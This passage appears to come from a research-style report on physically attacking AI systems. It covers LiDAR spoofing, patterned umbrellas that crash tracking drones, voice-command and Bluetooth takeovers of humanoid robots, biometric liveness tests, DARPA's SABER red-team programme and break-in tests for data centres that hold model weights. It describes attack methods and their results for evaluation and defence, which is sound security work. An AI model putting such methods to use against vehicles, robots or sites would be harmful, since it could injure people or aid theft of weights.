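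Even a system-level success in this study only means that the car didn't display the sign. The driver could still see it, though the stickers might make it harder to recognise. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. A full test would have to measure whether the car stopped.

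### LiDAR spoofing at driving speed

Before 2025, researchers had tested LiDAR spoofing only on targets moving at about 5 km/h or less, from at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that could aim at a sensor on a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. A person drove the car along a closed private road with a commercially available LiDAR on its roof, while the researchers tried to hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane from the sensor. They made four runs at each of six speeds.

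They tested two versions of the attack. The first, high-frequency removal (HFR), floods the sensor with laser pulses so that it loses the real reflections. Some newer sensors resist this by checking whether the pulses they receive match the ones they sent. The researchers designed the second, adaptive HFR (A-HFR), to get past that check. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the detection software found the pedestrian without an attack.

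| Distance to the pedestrian | HFR success (Livox Horizon) | Detection without attack (Livox Horizon) | A-HFR success (Hesai AT128) | Detection without attack (Hesai AT128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

HFR had a large effect. At 60 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react needs about 28 metres to stop, 20 of them for braking. At that distance, the pedestrian was almost completely hidden from the software, which would normally have detected them every time.

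The A-HFR results are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate there may mean the attack had no effect. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, but by the time the car had to start braking, the software could apparently detect the pedestrian about as well as usual.

A person was driving in the high-speed runs, so they don't show what a self-driving car would have done. Sato and colleagues tested this separately with a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under HFR, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the researchers spoofed a wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there. They argue that the same thing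 would very likely happen at higher speeds. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the development vehicle used a different LiDAR from the ones in the table.

Hiding an object is harder than faking one here too. Sato and colleagues note that a removal attack has to work for at least several consecutive frames, whereas a false obstacle could cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how hiding an object from LiDAR could lead to a collision, but only if the attack is nearly continuous and the car relies mainly on LiDAR when its sensors disagree. A car that gives more weight to its cameras might still detect the object.

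HFR and A-HFR replace part of the scene with a distinctive random pattern, and Sato and colleagues suggest that a car could detect the pattern and slow down. The team's later journal article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers both carrying out the attacks and detecting them.

In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers spoofed the LiDAR that a real robot used to work out its position on a long journey, which they say nobody had done before. An attacker willing to touch the vehicle may be able to use tape instead of a laser. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes an attack in which researchers in Munich stick a special tape over a LiDAR or camera, both of which are within reach of anyone standing next to a parked car.

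### Drones that follow people

The clearest physical attack on complete products targets small drones that follow and film a person. In *FlyTrap* (2025), the person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern. The drone's tracking software locks on to a small part of the pattern and treats the person as farther away than they are, so the drone flies closer.

The researchers tried this on three consumer drones without knowing how their software worked. They set the DJI Mini 4 Pro to follow from 12 metres away, and it came close enough for them to shoot it down with a net gun. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which normally follow from about two metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of attempts respectively. The researchers used products already on sale, changed only what the camera saw, and scored the attack by what the drone did. The other studies in this section only partly share these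 strengths.

The attack works only if the drone is tracking the person with the umbrella. That person might have a good reason to use it, for instance if a stalker is flying the drone.

### Humanoid robots

Much of the published security testing of humanoid robots concerns models made by the Chinese company Unitree. These tests often combine physical and digital attacks on the same robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes taking apart a Unitree G1, examining its hardware and files, and monitoring its network traffic. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that an attacker can take full control of a G1 through a flaw in how it sets up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth.

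Opening the robot is hardware access, but the Bluetooth attack is a digital intrusion, even though the attacker has to be nearby. The two are connected because the Bluetooth attack uses encryption keys that are the same in every G1. Someone who gets the keys from one robot, perhaps one they bought, can use them against any other G1 within radio range, even if its owner guards it against tampering.

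A talk at the 39C3 hacker congress, *Skynet Starter Kit*, described Unitree's hardware interfaces, short-range radio links and internet connections as separate routes for an attacker. heise's *39C3* reports that the speakers remotely controlled a Unitree G1 robot without ever having physical access to it or knowing its pairing password. Unitree responded that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware.

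The speakers also made the robot's AI agent execute system commands by speaking to it. At another event, GEEKCon in Shanghai, participants reportedly took over an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by voice alone. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), that robot then compromised a second, offline robot over a short-range radio link in less than three minutes. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* gives a similar account. Both are brief, secondhand reports of a demonstration, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

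A spoken command is hard to classify as a physical or non-physical attack. The attacker has to make a sound that the robot's microphone can pick up, much like putting a note in front of its camera, but the microphone is also meant for the owner's orders. It seems best to count speech as physical when the attacker has to be within earshot, and to record separately that the robot failed to check who was speaking.

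A robot can also cause physical harm after an entirely digital attack. *Not an Accident* (2026) tested safety filters meant to keep a humanoid's arms from hitting things. The researchers inserted an extra goal into the robot's task, which moved its arm towards an obstacle. When the robot continued to its original goal, the arm hit the obstacle. The same failure occurred in simulation, and on a real humanoid with every type of filter they tried on it. However, the attacker needs a way to change the robot's goals, which being in the same room doesn't necessarily provide.

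| What the attacker does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|
| Opens a patterned umbrella in front of a drone | Physical (manipulated surroundings) |
| Speaks to a humanoid's AI agent | Physical if the attacker has to be within earshot |
| Uses one robot to compromise another by radio | Digital |
| Exploits a humanoid's Wi-Fi setup over Bluetooth | Digital |
| Dismantles a robot and reads its files | Physical (hardware access) |
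| Inserts an extra goal into a robot's task | Digital, with a physical consequence |

Keeping strangers away from a robot helps its owner guard against the umbrella and spoken-command attacks, but it helps much less against a radio attack that works through a wall.

### Unnamed cars and missing robotaxis

Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to name the cars they tested. They list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, and used four of the five. Someone who owns one of these can't tell whether it's C2, the car that missed the stop sign. The researchers told C2's manufacturer about the problem, but outsiders don't know which car it is, so they can't check whether a software update has fixed it. An update could also have made one of the other cars easier to fool.

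The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it includes every car sold by all five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of the brands. Models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

Robotaxis are largely missing from this evidence. Researchers usually can't buy one, and attacking one in service could injure passengers. By contrast, they can rent a family car, and Fanatical Futurist puts the price of the humanoid at GEEKCon at about $14,200. Sato and colleagues notified several companies that use LiDAR in self-driving vehicles. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures, so their results show that the sensors are vulnerable, but not whether an attacked robotaxi would hit anyone.

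Many of the more alarming attacks haven't been demonstrated on a car that is on sale. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of a self-driving car and displays a series of patterns that lead it to a destination the attacker chose. The researchers tested this in a simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a miniature self-driving car. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Whether that causes a collision would depend on the vehicle's other sensors and how it handles conflicting measurements, as with attacks on LiDAR.

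Manufacturers could answer many of these questions, because they know how long their cars take to memorise a sign and can test at full speed on their own tracks. But they have little reason to publish attacks that work. Wang and colleagues' 28 failures are valuable partly because academics, who have little incentive to report failed attacks, seldom publish such results. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers about a type of attack measures how much attention researchers pay to it and is weak evidence of how likely it is to happen.

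## Standard tests that end in a certificate

Makers of face and fingerprint recognition systems have more reason than car makers to let outsiders attack their products. Many of their customers, such as banks and government bodies, want proof that a system can tell a living person from a photograph or a mask. Specialist laboratories sell a test that provides this proof. The tester presents fakes to the system, which is called a presentation attack, and the result depends on how many the system accepts.

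The rules for the test come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard whose current edition dates from January 2023. It defines the error rates and the principles of testing but sets no pass mark (ISO, 2023).

### Two error rates

The standard groups fakes by how people make them. Fake fingerprints moulded in the same way from the same material belong to one "species", whoever's finger they copy. A laboratory reports two rates:

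- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = fakes of one species that the system classes as genuine ÷ all presentations of that species
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine presentations that the system classes as fakes ÷ all genuine presentations

Neither rate means much alone. For example, a system that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero. Makers can usually lower one rate by changing how readily the system flags an attack, but this raises the other.

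Both rates describe the part of the system that detects fakes. In a full-system test, the fake must also match an enrolled person, and the laboratory reports the share of fakes that the system accepts as that person. Some attackers instead want the system not to recognize them. ISO mentions someone forced to unlock a device, who might disguise their features so that it stays locked. The patterned eyewear in earlier studies was also used to avoid recognition.

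ISO gives an example of why a laboratory should report results for each species of fake separately. A laboratory tests two systems with ten species, making 100 presentations of each. The first system detects more fakes overall (90%, against 85% for the second) but misses every fake of the tenth species. An attacker who discovers this can get in every time, so the second system is safer unless something else stops people from using the tenth species.

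### How a laboratory runs the test

iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from an accredited American laboratory, describes two levels of the test. The figures below are for tests of fake detection alone.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fakes | Photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| Limit on materials per species | $30 | $300 |
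| Species of fake | 6 | 5 |
| People taking part | 10 | 10 |
| Attack presentations | 900 | 750 |
| Fakes that may get through | 0% | 1% |
| Duration | 4–6 weeks | 6–8 weeks |

The laboratory first reviews how the product works, then selects relevant attacks without letting the client choose them. iBeta has since added a third level, with looser limits on time and money. *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post by iBeta staff in Biometric Update, describes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and lighting arranged to suit the attack. A Yoti product was the first to pass this level, in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

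iBeta says that clients who pass may claim conformance with the ISO standard but not certification. Its guide attributes the levels to the standard, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary entry, says they belong to iBeta's own programme.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, issues certificates. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allow fakes a success rate of up to 15% at the first level and 7% at the second. iBeta's version of this test presents 14 types of fake 150 times each, so a product could accept one type 22 times and still meet the 15% limit. iBeta's own scheme has a limit of zero, but iBeta calls the FIDO route more rigorous. FIDO always includes the more sophisticated fakes and also tests how well the product recognises ordinary users, so a buyer can't compare the two schemes by their pass marks.

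### What zero successes can prove

iBeta's Level 1 test also works out at 150 presentations of each species. Suppose that none of the 150 paper masks gets through. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

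If no attempt succeeds, the rule of three approximates the upper limit on the true success rate as 3 divided by the number of attempts. The full-system version of the test has only 60 presentations of each species, so with zero successes the true rate could still be about 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with every species, all unsuccessful.

The risk from a 2% success rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. A mask that works 2% of the time gives an attacker about a 10% chance of getting into a phone that locks after five failures, and about a 64% chance if the phone allows 50 tries.

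The 150 attempts aren't fully independent, because they involve only ten people, or 15 attempts per person if divided equally. In the extreme case where masks of some people always worked and masks of others never did, 150 attempts would provide no more information than ten, and the true success rate could be as high as about 26% even with zero successes. The actual upper limit is somewhere between 2% and 26%. ISO accordingly says that the uncertainty depends on the number of fakes and people as well as the number of presentations.

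The separate limits for each species matter more than a pooled limit, because an attacker will use whichever species works best. Pooling all 900 presentations would bring the limit down to about 0.3%, but this works only if all six species have the same success rate.

Even then, the limit covers only the species in the test. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the fakes that people might make, so testers can't generalise from their sample as an opinion pollster can from a random sample of a population. ISO says that a fake fingerprint's age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture of materials can all affect the result. Current materials alone could give tens of thousands of species. A proper analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

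### Results from public evaluations

Two American government bodies have run larger comparisons. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. The table shows the best result for each kind of fake used to impersonate someone else, with the algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine images.

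| Kind of fake | Images | Fakes missed by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or tablet, with its edges and the person's hands in view | 1,417 | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in so that edges and hands are out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% |

These figures overstate how well any single product would do across all the fakes, because different algorithms came first for different fakes. However, NIST found that averaging the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single one for every kind of impersonation. Error rates rose for every algorithm when the images were zoomed in so that edges and hands disappeared, so some algorithms had probably learned to detect the edge of a tablet instead of signs that the face was fake. An attacker can remove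 that clue by holding the tablet closer to the camera.

Detection was often harder when the attacker only wanted to avoid recognition. For type 4, the best algorithm missed 62% of the fakes at the same setting. The evaluation, now three years old, covered only software that judges a finished image, so a phone with a depth sensor might do much better.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested systems more recently at a facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports March 2026 results for 18 systems. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something, such as turn their head, and 12 were passive. Three active systems and only one passive system kept their APCER within the DHS threshold. That passive system, made by Paravision, missed 1.7% of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One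 active system stopped every fake but refused about 6% of genuine users, which was slightly too many to pass.

Which system looks best also depends on the kind of fake. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company Aware says its active entry blocked all attacks in classes A and B, and its passive entry blocked all attacks in class C.

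An earlier DHS evaluation found even larger differences. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes 21 systems, 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Four systems stopped every attack. Another missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, which are about the cheapest fakes available. The median system missed only 2% of these. The active systems failed for 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, so a bank that chose one for its security could lock out many older customers.

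Paravision's results allow a rough comparison between an iBeta pass and the public DHS evaluation. Paravision says in *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* that its product let no fakes through in iBeta's Level 2 test. If that test had the usual 750 presentations, a product that missed 1.7% of every species of fake would have had almost no chance of a perfect score. The DHS fakes or conditions were therefore probably harder, unless Paravision entered a different version of its product.

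### Four levels of protection for hardware

Separate schemes grade how well hardware withstands an attacker with physical access to it. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificates. The standard defines four levels of physical security.

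| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of a break-in from any direction, with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage or temperature and deliberately induced faults |

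These levels grade the protection and describe the attacker only indirectly. A Level 2 seal does little to protect a delivery robot kept overnight in an unlocked shed, because a thief can copy the keys and leave long before anyone notices the broken seal.

A module's overall level is the lowest level it gets in any of the areas tested, and physical security is only one of those areas. Software can also get a certificate without any physical protection of its own, so a company that says its AI server uses "FIPS-validated encryption" may mean only that the server runs a validated software library.

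### Adding up an attacker's effort

The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and estimate the effort each attack takes, which the framework calls "attack potential". The published method scores each attack on five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

Suppose someone wants to get through a face-recognition door at a data centre by wearing a silicone mask of an employee. They model the mask on photographs from social media and need several evenings at the door to get the mask and the lighting right.

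| Factor | Published scale | Mask attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From 0 for up to a day to 19 for over six months | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | Specialised: 4 |
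| **Total** | | **15** |

In the general version of the method, totals of 0 to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as beyond High. The mask attack needs Moderate potential. If it worked, the most anyone could claim is that the door resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, and only if no easier attack also worked.

Two evaluators could reasonably judge the same attack differently and reach different totals. If the attacker could make the mask in two weeks (2 points instead of 4) and needed only one visit (1 instead of 4), the total would be 10, which falls in the Enhanced-Basic band. ISO recommends a similar approach for presentation attacks, in which the tester assumes that the attacker uses the best possible fake and then rates the effort and expertise needed to make it.

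This method has a big advantage over a fixed list of fakes because evaluators can include attacks that nobody had thought of when the standard was written. But the result depends more on the evaluators' skill.

### Certificates for AI hardware

Certificates under both schemes usually cover a component that stores keys. Apple holds FIPS 140 certificates for the key store in its own chips. A laboratory tested Google's Titan M2, the security chip in some Pixel phones, at the most demanding Common Criteria level for resistance to attack. Both companies' phones also run AI models, but the certificates don't cover those models or the main memory that holds their weights while they run.

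The usual certified device in data centres is a hardware security module, a separate unit that stores keys and often has a Level 3 certificate. A company can use one to guard the key that decrypts its model weights, but the module can't protect the weights once they reach a processor.

No leading AI accelerator appears to hold a certificate that covers the whole device, including its memory, against someone who can open it. This isn't surprising, because Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory connection from their security promises for server processors. A maker could more easily get a certificate for a small security chip inside the accelerator, but buyers would have to read it closely to see that it covered only that chip.

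### What vehicle and machinery rules require

UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of vehicles. In the European Union it has applied to new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2022, and to all new vehicles of these kinds since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply it, so the four cars in the traffic-sign study didn't need approval under it to be sold there.

The regulation's list of threats includes physical tampering: unauthorised hardware added to a vehicle, genuine sensors replaced with unauthorised ones, and false sensor readings, for which it gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. It is less clear whether a manufacturer also has to consider a sticker on a stop sign.

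Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, protect against them, and test whether the protections work. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, must then test a sample of the protections on an actual vehicle, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated as high. The regulation sets no list of physical attacks and no maximum success rate. If the manufacturer rates tampering with a camera as a low risk and the authority accepts this, the tests may not include it.

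The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027 and will apply to machines including warehouse robots. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Manufacturers will also have to protect safety-critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, from deliberate corruption. The machine will have to record any interference with that hardware.

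The manufacturer must assess the risks, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a physical attack test. An outside body must assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. That body may ask for tests, but the regulation doesn't specify which attacks to try. The regulation covers hazards, so it also leaves out theft of the robot's model weights.

### Should regulators require a standard attack test?

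The strongest argument for a standard test is that it lets buyers compare products. Without one, the maker of the system that missed 88% of screens and printouts could publish a convincing video of it rejecting a few photographs. An accredited laboratory that picks its own attacks would probably have caught the problem in the first week. A known pass mark also gives makers a reason to fix weaknesses before selling the product.

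Repeatability is a weaker argument for standard tests than it seems. NIST used stored images, so it could repeat its evaluation exactly, but the evaluation didn't test the camera or involve a live user. In tests with real masks, the results depend heavily on the tester's skill. ISO warns that error rates from similar tests may not be comparable, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. Comparisons are therefore most trustworthy between products that the same laboratory tested in the same round.

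Publishing only the passes also makes products harder to compare. Paravision, which did well in the DHS evaluation and so stands to benefit from this criticism, notes that iBeta's public reports confirm a pass but don't give the refusal rate for genuine users. The limit for that rate is often 15%. iBeta also allows a retry after a failure in the testing phase. A product that accepts 0.2% of attack presentations of every species has about a 17% chance of getting through 900 of them without accepting any. With one retry, the chance rises to about 30%, even if the maker doesn't change the product.

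Fixed lists of attacks become less useful as makers learn what to expect, because they can train a system on those fakes without making it much better at detecting others. Standards bodies update their lists, as the FIDO Alliance did in 2023 when it added deepfake videos, but attackers can change their methods between editions. The ISO test covers only attacks at the sensor, so a product can pass and still accept a false video fed in behind the camera. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara, which certifies digital identity services, updated its criteria in July 2026 to match new NIST guidelines that address these attacks separately.

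Certificates also become outdated in two ways. The product may change, and ISO says that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. This is a problem for AI systems, whose makers may replace the model every few months. Attacks can also become cheaper while the product stays the same, as happened with devices that record server memory traffic. An expiry date addresses neither problem very well. Under Regulation 155, the certificate for a manufacturer's security management lasts up to three years, which is long enough for a new attack to spread.

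NIST kept its fakes secret before the evaluation, so developers couldn't tune their algorithms to the exact test. Afterwards it named only the fakes that several developers could already detect well. A bank reading the results therefore can't tell which kind of fake got past the best algorithm 13% of the time. A regulator could require both a published set of attacks for comparison and a secret set that the laboratory changes every year, with a retest whenever the maker replaces the model.

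## Red-team exercises against military systems and computing sites

In a red-team exercise, the attackers get a goal and choose how to reach it, which may involve attacking the product, the people around it or the building. A certification laboratory, by contrast, tries an agreed range of attacks on one product. Red-team exercises suit military vehicles and data centres because a determined enemy would also choose its own method. The owner usually wants to keep the results secret.

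### Why DARPA wants field tests

The most ambitious public plan for such exercises is SABER, a two-year programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its premise, as the programme's manager told bidders in the slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), is that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The call for proposals, which has the same title (DARPA, 2025), adds that researchers have typically had full control of the model's input and free access to its weights. It treats the success rates of their attacks as an upper bound on what an enemy could do in the field.

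The traffic-sign study supports this up to a point, since the published attacks mostly failed on real cars. But laboratory figures aren't an upper bound. In the same study, attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there scored higher once the researchers took the car's memory into account. An enemy who combines several methods might also do better than any single method does in a laboratory, which is part of DARPA's reason for running the programme.

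The premise is also slightly overstated for civilian products, because the patterned umbrella brought down consumer drones. It may well be true of military systems, but outsiders can't check, since any earlier demonstration could be classified.

### Combining four kinds of attack

DARPA calls its mixture of methods PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. The physical methods include printed patches and decoys, and the adversarial AI methods compute the patterns that go on them. Cyber methods break into software and networks. Electronic warfare directs energy at a sensor or radio link to corrupt or block what it receives.

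The red team links these methods into an "AI kill chain", a sequence of steps that ends with the AI producing wrong or useless output. For example, the team might break into a data store to copy a vehicle's vision model, use the copy to design a patch, and place the patch beside the vehicle's route. Bastian's slides mark eight points of attack, starting with the landscape where sensors gather training data. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

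The attack has to work through the AI, whatever route the team takes. The team may change a vehicle's steering by altering the model's weights or its sensor input, but it may not take over the steering directly. This is similar to the rule that a physical-security test should be scored by its effect on the AI system. DARPA would still need to score the patch and the break-in separately.

The programme concentrates on models that interpret sensor data. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that large language models were outside the exercises. SABER therefore won't show whether a printed note could redirect a military robot that takes its plans from a vision-language model.

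### Two exercises

According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, the red team will test ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The plan has two exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, LiDAR, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
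| Red team's goal | Reduce the vehicle's average speed towards its destination | Make more reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Location given for budgeting | Seattle | West Point, New York |

One bidder's question assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA programme, and DARPA's answer didn't correct this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four RACER vehicles searching for a simulated enemy at Fort Knox, moving and detecting targets on their own while a person approved any shot. Nobody in the demonstration played an attacker trying to fool the vehicles.

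Each SABER exercise lasts nine months, with events of at least a week in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. According to the call for proposals, the red team receives no passwords, model weights or backdoors beforehand. The later FAQ says DARPA will also try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. If DARPA keeps the two kinds of run separate, it could measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, which most of the laboratory studies can't do.

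According to the FAQ, bidders should also plan for several sensors at once, which are harder to fool than one camera. The red team may learn from one event to the next, but the defenders' job is to provide the systems. The defenders will receive feedback, but making the systems more robust is outside the programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) presents one SABER contract as defensive work, but the programme pays for attacks and assessment.

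### Scoring the red team

DARPA plans to score the red team with a measure it calls AI red team effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

- *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack.
- *T* is the time the team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *C* is the cost of the attack, scaled in the same way.
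- The three *θ* values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in that exercise.

If an attack cuts a vehicle's normal average speed from 20 km/h to 10 km/h, *P* is 0.5. With *T* at 0.4, *C* at 0.3 and equal weights, the denominator is 0.4 and ARTE is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last events, which here means reaching 3.5. The team could do this by cutting the sum of *T* and *C* from 0.7 to about 0.36, without slowing the vehicle any further.

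That would be a real improvement, because an attack that anyone can prepare in an afternoon is more dangerous than one that takes a month. But the ARTE score alone wouldn't show whether the attacks had become more damaging or just took less time or money to prepare. The weights may also change between exercises, and DARPA will set the scaling of time and cost from each exercise's first results, so a score of 3 wouldn't mean the same for the drone as for the vehicle.

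For the drone, the slides also pair the rate of mission success without an attack with the rate of mission *failure* under attack. Taken literally, this means better attacks would raise *P* and lower the team's score. The call for proposals avoids this problem if DARPA uses the success rate both times.

### Can SABER test its own hypothesis?

In a slide presentation, Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest PACE methods and tools can assess military AI more effectively than a team without them. In the first event of each exercise, the team may use only existing methods, which provides a baseline. DARPA then adds the new tools and checks whether the score rises.

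By the ninth month, however, the red team will also have had months to study the vehicle, so it would probably have improved somewhat even with the old tools. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the effect of practice from that of the new tools, as would a few runs with the old tools at the last event, but the published plan includes neither. The plan is still a good way to find weaknesses, but a 40% improvement would be weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks.

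Average speed is also an incomplete measure of harm. An attack that makes a vehicle stop and one that makes it drive at a group of soldiers might both delay its arrival, and both could get the same score. DARPA would need to report what the vehicles did in each run as well as their speed.

### Awards, but no public results

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first contracts with public dates came later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. BidPulsar, another site that republishes contract notices, lists an award of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin on the same date. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part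 in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

No results from a SABER exercise appear to be public as of early October 2026, and DARPA doesn't seem to have announced that one has taken place. The schedule puts the first exercise in months 5 to 13. If the months are counted from the February contracts, it would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the one with drones would end in November 2027, so the lack of results so far isn't a sign of failure.

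The results may remain unpublished even after the exercises end, because participants need at least a SECRET clearance and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. For now, SABER describes in detail how someone might test military AI in the field, but provides no evidence of how well the attacks work there.

### Breaking into a data centre on purpose

A red team at a data centre or AI laboratory might try to reach a machine that holds model weights, attach something to it, or leave with a copy of the weights. It may never need to fool a model. The owner should agree the scope in advance with everyone who controls the site, as the Iowa courthouse case showed.

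A full test covers several kinds of weakness, and each needs its own score.

| Part of the test | What the tester tries | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Getting past gates, reception and loading bays without permission | The furthest point reached, and who or what stopped the tester |
| Badges | Using a lost, expired or borrowed badge, or wearing none | Which doors opened, and whether anyone asked questions |
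| Unattended machines | Finding unlocked laptops, open racks or drives awaiting disposal | What an attacker could have read, changed or taken |
| Planted devices | Leaving a harmless stand-in for a recording device | How long it stayed there before somebody found it |
| Insiders | Starting with the access of a cleaner, technician or researcher | What that person could reach beyond what their job requires |

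Red-team exercises should cover offices as well as server halls. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them to confine weights increasingly to data centres. Until they do, an office may be a more rewarding target for a thief than a guarded server hall.

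Guards can stop an intruder only if they arrive before the intruder finishes, so the outcome depends on how much work remains when the first alarm goes off. Suppose an intruder needs three minutes to get from the outer door to the server and another three to attach a device, about as long as Goodin reported for the attack on encrypted memory. Guards who need five minutes would arrive in time if the outer door raised the alarm, but two minutes late if the first alarm came from the server rack. When a tester reaches a server, a weak door may therefore not be the cause. The owner could fix the problem with a better sensor on the door, a slower route to the rack or faster guards, and testers should report which one would help.

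Break-in tests are also too few to give a reliable success rate. If three separate attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the paper masks. The attempts also won't be fully independent, since guards who have caught one tester will be looking out for the next. A physical penetration test is much better at showing that a particular route works than that a building is secure.

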